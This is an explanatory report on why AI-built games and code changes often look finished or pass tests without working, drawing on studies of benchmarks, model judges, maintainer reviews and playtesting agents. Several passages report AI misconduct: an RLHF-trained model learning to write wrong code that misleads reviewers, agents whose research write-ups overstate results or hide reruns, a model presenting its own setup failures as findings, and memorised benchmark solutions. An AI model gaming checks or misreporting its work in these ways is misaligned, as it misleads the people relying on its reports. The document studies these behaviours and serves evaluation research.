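Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all games work. If 60% of working human-made games look polished and only 15% of broken ones do, a polished game has an 80% chance of working. If an AI model makes 95% of its working games and 85% of its broken ones look polished, the chance is 53%, barely above the initial 50%. A person whose instincts come from human-made games is probably using something like the 80% figure to judge AI-generated ones.

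In *GameCraft-Bench*, the link between how good a game looked and how well its rules worked varied by model, so polish may still be a sign of working rules for some models.

An experiment in *SWE-Game* shows that a game's appearance can improve without the rest of the game improving. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 build all 41 games from short briefs, once with a video of the original game and once without, and a model judge scored the results. With the video, visual presentation scores rose by 6.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.0 for Opus 5, while content scores fell by 6.0 and 9.9 points, respectively. Gameplay scores rose by 10.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna but fell by 3.9 for Opus 5. Some of these changes could be chance, but presentation was the only one of the four categories in which both models clearly improved.

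Reviewers who use AI-built software for longer have also noticed that it can look finished before it is. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, a newsletter review of GPT-6 Astra, warns that "a beautiful first result isn’t always a finished product". The reviewers liked many of Astra's designs but got better results from Claude Fable 5.1 on complicated apps. Astra also tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need. These make an app look fuller but add more parts that may not work.

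Authors also use their prompt as the checklist for testing. Someone who asked for a door that opens at 30 points will collect 30 points and look at the door. They are much less likely to test requirements they never thought to write down, which are the ones the model is most likely to have missed. This is an inference from how people use prompts, and none of the studies here covered authors testing their own one-prompt games.

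### Do attractive programs seem easier to use?

Interface design researchers have studied a related effect since the 1990s. In *Apparent usability vs. inherent usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) showed 252 people 26 layouts for a cash machine screen. The participants rated how beautiful each layout was and how easy it looked to use. The two ratings correlated at about 0.59, and apparent ease was more closely related to beauty than to the features that actually make a layout easier to use.

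Participants in that study didn't use the machine, so they had little besides its appearance to judge it by. In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had people operate a simulated cash machine and made it harder to use for some of them. Participants' usability ratings afterwards still depended on how the screen looked, while the difficulty made no clear difference.

Later work found the opposite. In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch and colleagues (2012) had 80 people shop in an online store that was either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. Afterwards, people who had struggled with the store rated it less attractive, apparently because it had frustrated them. The store's looks didn't affect how usable participants thought it was after using it.

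The two results may be compatible if looks matter most when nothing goes badly wrong. Authors would then be likely to overrate a first pass, because the happy path is usually the part that works, and an author who plays only that part meets no frustration to offset the appeal of the screen. But all three studies asked about ease of use, and a program can be easy to use and still give the wrong score. They also used interfaces that people had designed, so applying their results to AI-built games is a guess.

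### Programmers who felt faster

In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared how fast programmers felt with how fast they were. According to Willison, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer.

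According to Fortune, the result surprised both the researchers and the developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% longer to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been tiny. It's more certain that the developers misjudged the effect, because even at 2% longer they would have been wrong about its direction. The trial covered 246 tasks, about 15 per developer, and that much experience didn't correct the mistake.

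The slowdown finding is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the study so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One developer was avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and twenty without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people more selective.

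AI probably speeds these developers up now, so their sense of being faster may be right. The update doesn't include a new figure for how much faster they felt, and METR still warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

The trial measured speed, and people can misjudge their speed while being right about whether the program works, so it shows only that experts can misjudge how AI-assisted work went, even in code they know well. Someone who makes a game from one prompt usually knows much less about the code. In the second experiment, some developers raised a point closer to the question of finished work. They told METR that the quality of the result, including how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI.

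### Twelve games that people called excellent

An outside reviewer has no stake in the prompt but usually has little time. *WebGameBench* checked its model judge, run at three levels of reasoning effort, by comparing its labels with those of five people who reviewed 43 of the AI-built games. Each game received two independent human tests.

The judge agreed with people about whether a game was usable 66.7% of the time at medium effort, 82.1% at high effort and 85.0% at the highest. When the options were excellent, usable and unusable, they agreed only 50.0% of the time at the highest effort. The judge rated 12 games usable that people had called excellent.

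The direction of the disagreements is more informative than the 50% agreement on exact labels. The comparison covered at most 43 games, and both percentages are possible only if it covered 40. The judge and the people therefore agreed on whether a game was usable in 34 cases and on the exact label in 20. Of the 20 disagreements, six were about whether the game was usable. The other 14 were about whether it was excellent or merely usable, and the judge was harsher in 12 of those. A split of 12 to 2 would be unlikely if both sides applied the same standard and made random errors.

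One explanation is that the people were lenient because they hadn't seen the faults. The broken level progression in the Tetris-like game, for example, was hard to check in a short session. In the Gold Miner game, the hook moved too fast for reliable progress, so a person playing normally would struggle to reach the shop, let alone get past it. The judge set up a state near the end of the level, went through the shop, and found that items bought there disappeared before the next level. It also found that the UNO-style game accepted illegal cards, which a player who follows the rules would never discover.

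The judge may also have been too strict. It checked games against a long specification and could mark one down for a departure that few players would mind. The farming game, for instance, handled a technology event differently from the specification, but a player who had never read the specification might not have noticed anything wrong. In six of 40 cases, the judge's labels also differed from people's on the easier question of whether a game was usable, so its labels can't simply be taken as correct.

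Both explanations probably apply to some of the 12. Two senior experts checked which boundary the disagreements fell on, but You and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's complaints were real and serious. Someone could settle this by reproducing each complaint by hand and asking players whether it bothered them. It would also help to know how often the two people who tested the same game agreed, since 50% means something different if people agree 60% of the time rather than 95%. You and colleagues rely on the judge for the usable rate and recommend human review for the excellent rate.

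Even if all 12 complaints were minor, the comparison shows how much a verdict depends on the standard used. People who play a whole game and like it have good reason to call it excellent, but they have very little basis for judging a shop they never reached.

### Training a model on quick checks

Training may also lead models to write programs that suit reviewers' habits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high scores from the second.

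Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to do this, so they trained the model on an imitation of a quick human check instead of on people's approval of its code. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one reviewer's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

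Ten students with Python experience then judged whether programs from before and after the training were correct. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked each program's correctness with a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

After training, the model was barely more likely to write a correct program, but the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 47.9% of the trained model's programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to less effort.

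Wen et al. found two likely reasons why reviewers accepted the trained model's wrong programs. These programs often passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on tests. In one example, a reviewer rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full tests, but accepted the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

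The researchers also trained a model with the full set of tests as the reward. It became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. A similar experiment is still missing for games, but this result supports the idea that training on checks that are easy to run produces software that passes them and fails later.

The evidence is limited, however. The model had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it wrote solutions to short programming puzzles rather than software with a visual interface. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few reviewers the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

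Later work has studied the same question in models instead of people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) examined models that train on their own verdicts, without a reference answer. This training assumes that a model's verdict on an answer tracks whether the answer is correct, and Zhou argues that the assumption fails for structural reasons.

Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the claims as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared in newer models. The expired claims included six of the eleven about flattery and deception. So the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% may not apply to today's models. Whether a current model has the problem depends on what its developer rewarded, which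 outsiders mostly can't see.

### A judge that only watches

An agent can review its own game by looking at screenshots or video, and many benchmarks do the same. *SWE-Game* has the most direct measurement of how well this works on AI-built games. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of automatic judge with human verdicts on the 1,200 behaviours that people had reviewed. One was a model that watched video of the game. The other was a set of executable checks, which are programs that operate the game and read the result from the game engine. For example, a check for spikes moves the character onto them and tests whether it loses health.

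Because 748 of the behaviours were defective, ordinary accuracy can mislead. A judge that called everything defective would be right 62% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by working out the success rate for each group separately and taking the average:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct behaviours accepted + share of defective behaviours caught)

A judge that calls everything defective catches 100% of the defects but accepts none of the correct behaviours, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

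| Judge | Correct behaviours accepted | Defective behaviours caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable checks | 90.93% | 94.25% | 92.59% |
| Model watching video | 81.41% | 75.40% | 78.41% |

The executable checks missed 43 of the 748 defects, while the video judge missed about 184. Video can show a character walking over spikes, but it may not show whether the program took away a life.

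At the rates in the table, a video judge will also raise many false alarms about a game that is nearly right. If two of a game's 36 behaviours were defective, the judge would catch 1.5 of them on average and also report about six behaviours that work. An agent acting on these reports would spend most of its effort repairing things that weren't broken. The executable checks would do better, catching 1.9 of the defects on average with about three false alarms, but someone would still need to go through the reports. The checks also depend on each game labelling its player, hazards and score in a standard way, which a game from an ordinary prompt doesn't do.

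The same study found that models are much better at judging visual quality. On 200 gameplay clips, a model's visual quality scores had a rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An agent that reviews its game by looking at it therefore judges the artwork well but the rules much less reliably.

### Models that judge their own work

When a model reviews its own first pass, it might also favour the work because it wrote it, though the evidence is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are often better. But when a strong model had answered a question wrongly, it was more likely than a weaker one to favour its own wrong answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

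Some of a model's apparent bias toward its own answers may just come from hard questions. If a question is too hard for a model, the model will both answer and judge badly, and some of its mistaken votes will go to its own answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how often a judge wrongly votes for its own answer with how often it wrongly votes for another model's incorrect answer. Across 37,448 questions, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

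That still leaves about half of them, and the effect doesn't seem to be fading. Of the 50 claims that Queen and Zou retested, only three had become stronger in newer models, including the claim that model judges prefer their own output. They retested each claim with its original setup, so if the original test didn't separate bias from difficulty, the retest doesn't either.

A model can also misjudge its work without comparing it with anyone else's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result doesn't show how the models judged their own work.

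*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A game-building agent could make a similar mistake by treating a fault in its own work as intended behaviour.

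Some first attempts are finished. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. But a basic chart has few hidden states, and anyone who looks at it can see most of what could be wrong, which is much less true of a game.

### Reports that claim too much

The author usually receives a message with the program, and it may describe the work as complete. Measuring how often such messages are wrong requires comparing them with independent tests. The closest figure for software in the studies here comes from *FeatureArc*. When agents finished a stage with their own tests passing, the stage still failed hidden tests 47.3% of the time. This includes cases where agents stopped testing early. It doesn't measure how often agents made false statements, because an agent can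 be wrong without misreporting what it did.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe clearer misreporting, in AI research rather than software. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method and gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a paper neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the target after an adjustment for how slowly it ran.

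Both models reported better results than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the numbers. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it isn't clear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The write-ups contained few direct falsehoods, so checking each sentence wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the researchers had to check the results themselves.

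Agents can also correct themselves when conditions favour it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. Other agents could rerun nearly everything, and a shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Someone who generates a game from one prompt normally gets a program and a short message, and no second agent has tried to reproduce the claims.

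## Does the same gap appear in software that passes its tests?

It does, but users never see part of the gap. Unlike a new game, an established software project already has automated tests written by its programmers. In a March 2026 study, maintainers of three such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed those tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't work. Others worked but were badly written, which matters more to the next programmer than to the user.

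### How a test suite scores a change

The bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code as it stood before anyone dealt with the request, and writes a change to that code. Two sets of tests then run on the result:

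- The first set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the problem.
- The second set, the regression tests, passes both before and after the fix, and fails if the change has broken something else.

The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

Suppose players report that the platform game's restart button doesn't reset the score. A programmer could write a test that sets the score to 20, calls `startGame`, and checks that the score is 0. The regression tests might check that a coin adds 10 points and that the door opens at 30. A change that resets the score but also starts a second game loop would pass all these tests, because none of them runs the game for a few frames after a restart. A change that copied the resetting code into three places would also pass, although anyone who later wanted to give the player five lives would have to find all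 three.

A test suite is therefore a good oracle for the cases its authors thought of and no oracle at all for the rest.

### Eighteen tasks and no finished work

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared test scores with a full review of the code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's trial of developer speed. Fifteen were from stdlib-js, which has about 8 million lines of code, and three were from hypothesis, which has about 100,000. Human programmers had previously taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

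The agent's submissions passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR's researchers reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks, asking whether a project could merge it (add it to the official code) without substantial further work. The answer was no for all 15, including four that had passed the tests. They looked for five kinds of failure:

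| Kind of failure | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or automatic style checks fail | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| The code is wordy, fragile or hard to maintain | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

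Every submission had at least three of these problems. But of the four that passed the tests, only one had a fault in its core function, so most of the work needed to make this code acceptable was on tests, documentation and tidying. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a human. They called these estimates very rough.

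One task shows how tests can leave the correct behaviour undecided. The agent had to write a function that runs given code on each element of a list. The agent's version skips gaps in the list and the human version doesn't, but none of the six tests uses a list with gaps. The reviewer wasn't sure which version was right. This is the same problem as deciding whether collected coins should return after a death.

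Four passing submissions are too few to say much about passing submissions in general. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four would be. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a private project might have accepted some of this code.

### What maintainers would accept

METR's second study, in March 2026, was much larger. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

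The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. They knew some of the changes they were reviewing were written by humans, but not which ones. They approved 68% of the 47 human-written changes.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was defective, because these maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human-written code that their own projects were already using. Some of those rejections were probably a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been about finishing touches. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally run during a review.

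METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by the human one:

Adjusted approval rate = share of the model's changes approved / 0.68

If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning they approve its work half as often as accepted human work. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted approval rates (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rates. The adjustment divides the approval rate by 0.68, so the 10.7-point difference between the two gaps implies an unadjusted approval rate of about 23%. The models therefore passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while maintainers approved their work on 23%, or 33% after adjusting for how strict they were with human work. So maintainers rejected about six in ten of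 the changes that passed, or about four in ten after the adjustment. The summary figure of "roughly half" lies between the two.

The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because the human baseline rests on only 47 changes. The true human approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their projects had merged them. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and makes the AI-written changes look a little worse than they should.

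### Broken code and untidy code

The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Only the first two resemble a game with a faulty rule. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. In those cases the tests passed even though the agent hadn't fixed the problem.

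The mix of functional errors and quality problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in the work that passed. With Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly changed, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on quality. These results suggest that as the Claude models improved, more of the gap came from untidy code and less from broken code, although the study has only 30 to 63 passing changes for each model.

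The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it's unclear whether pytest's gap was larger because its problems were harder for the models or because its maintainer was stricter.

METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after a maintainer's comments. Better prompts might also have solved many of the quality problems. A single attempt without feedback is the right condition for judging a first pass, but it understates what a programmer could get from the same model in an afternoon. Maintainers were instructed to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI because missing tests had been a problem in nearly every submission in the August study.

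The models are also old by now. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that AI progress quickly closes even large gaps of this kind. In the study, though, approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, so the gap may have been growing. But that difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release, so the data can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

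### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject a change that works. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests came from a human-written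 change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the group of problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 problems outside that group may contain more.

This could have undermined the March study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked the assumption by showing maintainers some failing changes for 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of those problems. Correcting for this made little difference to the results. The 27 problems weren't a random sample either, but they weren't chosen for being hard, which probably explains much of the contrast with the audit.

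A pass can also be misleading because the problems are public, and OpenAI found that models from several companies had memorised some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Engineers found that some tests were too strict and that, in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review found this second problem in 4.1% of the tasks. Wrong passes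 and wrong failures partly cancel out in a model's average score, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to use a particular change.

### Grading for acceptance

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and divided the grading criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

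Several of the checks address weaknesses in ordinary test suites. A language model can adapt the tests to the function names the agent chose, so that a solution isn't rejected over a name. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't show that the agent repaired anything.

A blocker can be a flaw that users wouldn't notice. One task requires a single function to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The text on the screen is identical. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

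Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness. A thorough agent meets conditions that it could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. These conditions are the closest match in ordinary software to the requirements that reviewers found missing in games.

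Scores fell from version 1.1 to the new version for all eight models that Cognition compared on both. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the thoroughness criteria, because the model solutions in the new tasks also change 67% more files on average.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 49.1%. A failed attempt counts as zero and a successful one as at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of attempts cleared every blocker. The share is higher if some of those attempts lost marks for style, so the score isn't necessarily the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. Up to 50.9% of attempts contained something a maintainer would refuse.

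Accepted human code also has gaps. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions, and it found a security flaw in one project.

### Whole web applications

All of these studies concern changes to existing projects. The most useful evidence on applications built from scratch, which are closer to a one-prompt game, comes from *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses 369 requests that people had typed into an internal service at Tencent. Half were 105 characters or shorter, and 63.4% left something important unspecified. Three models drafted checklists for the requests, and human experts confirmed them, giving 5,088 acceptance criteria. Each of 17 models then built every application once, working as a coding agent.

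A tester that follows a checklist can miss anything that isn't on it, so Liu and colleagues separated exploring from scoring. A program first adds a counter to every statement in the application's JavaScript to record whether it has run. An AI agent then uses the application in a browser, without seeing the code or the checklist. If three actions in a row reach no new code, a second model reads the parts that haven't run and suggests what to try next. The agent stops when it considers the testing complete or after 100 steps. Model judges then use a recording of the session to score the application's looks, usability and how many of the criteria it meets.

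The guidance helped modestly. On 360 applications built by Claude Opus 5, it raised the median share of functions that ran during testing from 91.9% to 94.3% and reduced the number of applications with less than 90% coverage from 139 to 99. The few below 70% hardly changed, usually because a defect, such as an error on the opening page, kept the agent from reaching the rest of the application.

However, coverage is a poor guide to two of the most common problems in games. It can't reveal a missing rule, because there is no code to report as unrun. It can also miss bugs that depend on when code runs. For example, a player who wins the platform game and then restarts has run every line of `startGame` twice without restarting in the middle of play.

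The applications did what people had asked for surprisingly often. Opus 5's met 96.7% of the functional criteria, and the average across all 17 models was 93.7%. Each application had about seven functional criteria, so by Dijkstra's arithmetic, 78% of Opus 5's applications and 62% of the average model's would have every requested function. The true shares are probably higher, because one broken page can fail several criteria, which concentrates the failures in fewer applications.

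Usability scores were much lower, at 69.6 out of 100 for Opus 5 and 60.1 on average. They cover things like feedback, recovery from mistakes and dead ends. The two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, and the average usability score rose to 75.7 when a different model did the judging. But there is good reason to expect some difference, because the checklists contain only what the user requested, and users don't ask for many of the things that make an application usable.

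An individual application's appearance was only a weak guide to its usability. Across applications, the two scores had a correlation of 0.36, so one accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Across models, the correlation was 0.85, so models that make better-looking applications also tend to make more usable ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with people's choices between pairs of applications, and the two agreed in 168 of 197 cases. In the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, they disagreed only once. In that pair, one application had a polished page but crashed when the player started the game, and the other had a plainer page with a working Sudoku. The person preferred the one that crashed, perhaps because they never started the game or because they cared more about the design.

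### Which findings carry over from games

Unstated requirements cause trouble both when agents fix existing software and when they build new games. An agent that fixes one copy of a bug but overlooks another makes much the same mistake as one that builds a restart button but forgets the loop that is already running. This mistake is easier to avoid in a mature project because the existing code and conventions contain clues about what people expect, while a one-sentence request for a new game contains almost none.

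A polished appearance is also weak evidence that a web application works. A change to a library such as scikit-learn usually has no appearance to judge, so people rely on passing tests to decide whether the work is finished. Tests are better evidence than a screenshot, since they at least run the code.

Objections to code style and documentation have no real counterpart in playtesting. They may matter less if AI agents do most future maintenance, but METR considers that somewhat unlikely because readable code and good tests help any large project. The exploits found in playtesting are similar to security flaws in applications that work correctly for honest users.

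The evidence is least certain for defects that depend on timing or long use. Most tests in these benchmarks check short, fixed sequences, and WebCraftBench ends a session after 100 steps, so these studies would rarely detect a program that slows down after forty rounds. They report few such defects, but this isn't evidence that ordinary software has fewer of them.

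## How much do playtesting and revision repair?

Playtesting and revision repair many defects, but rarely all of them. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models build 200 browser games in three ways. Games that a model wrote in a single pass met 29.7% of their requirements on average. The average was 52.2% when an agent also built and ran each game, and 66.8% when a second agent played it and reported what went wrong.

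The 200 tasks form a benchmark called PlaytestArena. Five people with backgrounds in computing or game design wrote a short prompt for each game and 1,548 criteria in all, between 5 and 17 per game. A typical criterion is that enemies move toward the player. A model judge, GPT-5.5, played each finished game with mouse and keyboard and marked every criterion as passed or failed. People who played the same 200 games agreed with the judge on 87.9% of the criteria and with one another on 91.4%, so the judge was nearly as reliable as a second person.

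| Model | Single pass | Builds and runs the game | Plays the game and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.8% | 45.5% | 56.9% |
| Average | 29.7% | 52.2% | 66.8% |

At a pass rate of 66.8%, a game with the average of 7.7 criteria still fails two or three of them. If each criterion passed or failed independently, Dijkstra's method of multiplying the probabilities would give only about 4% of games passing everything. The true share is probably higher, but most games clearly still had at least one fault after playtesting.

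### One round of the loop

The system in the last column is called Play2Code. If it receives the prompt for the platform game, a game agent writes a design and a short guide to the controls and the goal, then makes the artwork and writes the code. The agent then builds the program, runs a quick automatic test and fixes any errors.

A playtesting agent then opens the game in a browser. It gets screenshots and the guide, but not the code, the browser's error messages or the benchmark's criteria. It has to try at least two different approaches before it calls a level blocked. If it collected all three coins and the door stayed shut, its report would describe how the run ended, list the actions that led to it, rank the problems by severity and suggest a fix, such as checking the condition that opens the door. The game agent decides which suggestions to follow, changes the code and submits a new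 build.

The loop can run for up to five rounds, but it ends early if the playtester is confident that it has completed the game or reached an ending. The average game took 3.24 rounds, and 93.5% of games stopped before the fifth. About a third of the criteria were still failing, so the playtester must often have accepted unfinished games.

The guide may be part of the reason. The game agent writes it, so a rule the agent left out of the game could easily be missing from the guide too. If both omit the rule that spikes take away a life, the playtester can walk over them and see nothing to report.

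### What playing adds

The 14.6-point gap between the second and third methods can't all come from playing. The second method, an existing system called OpenGame, uses a different agent program from the third, Play2Code. Play2Code also keeps notes on the current game and earlier ones, and it costs more. On a sample of the tasks with GPT-5.4, a game cost about $5 in a single pass, $12 with OpenGame and $17 with Play2Code.

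Huang and colleagues separated some of these effects by removing parts of Play2Code.

| Version of Play2Code, with GPT-5.4 | Score |
|---|---|
| No playtester: the game agent rereads its own code, with all notes | 58.7% |
| Playtester, no notes | 64.1% |
| Playtester, with notes on the current game | 69.3% |
| The same, plus each agent's own notes from earlier games | 71.8% |
| The same, plus notes that both agents share | 72.3% |

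The best estimate of what the playtester adds is 13.6 points, the difference between the first and last rows, because both versions have the full set of notes. The notes add 8.2 points when the playtester is present. Without notes on earlier attempts, the game agent often retried fixes it had discarded.

The comparison doesn't show whether the playtester has to be a separate agent. The version without one only reread its code, so an agent that played its own game might have gained just as much. The comparison also didn't include a version that spent the playtester's share of the money on something else, such as writing three complete games and keeping the best.

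### When revision stops helping

Huang and colleagues sorted the games by how much their scores rose over five rounds. One group gained at most 10 points and levelled off early, another gained 10 to 15, and a third more than 15. They defined the groups by these gains, so the grouping can't explain why some games improved more than others.

*RSIGame* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Play2Code under stricter conditions. Play2Code and the study's own system received identical copies of the starting games and had the same limits, up to 30 rounds with 26 tool calls in each. The study used the 140 tasks from *GameCraft-Bench* and a different model judge from the one in the original study.

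| Model that built the Godot games | First version | After Play2Code | After RSIGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.26 | 50.74 | 64.53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.07 | 40.53 | 47.77 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.63 | 35.19 | 44.77 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.46 | 38.59 | 49.72 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest builder, Play2Code used about twelve times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as building the first version took, and raised the score by half a point. It improved GPT-5.5's first versions more when the model built the same games for the browser, the platform Play2Code was designed for. Scores there rose from 49.44 to 55.10.

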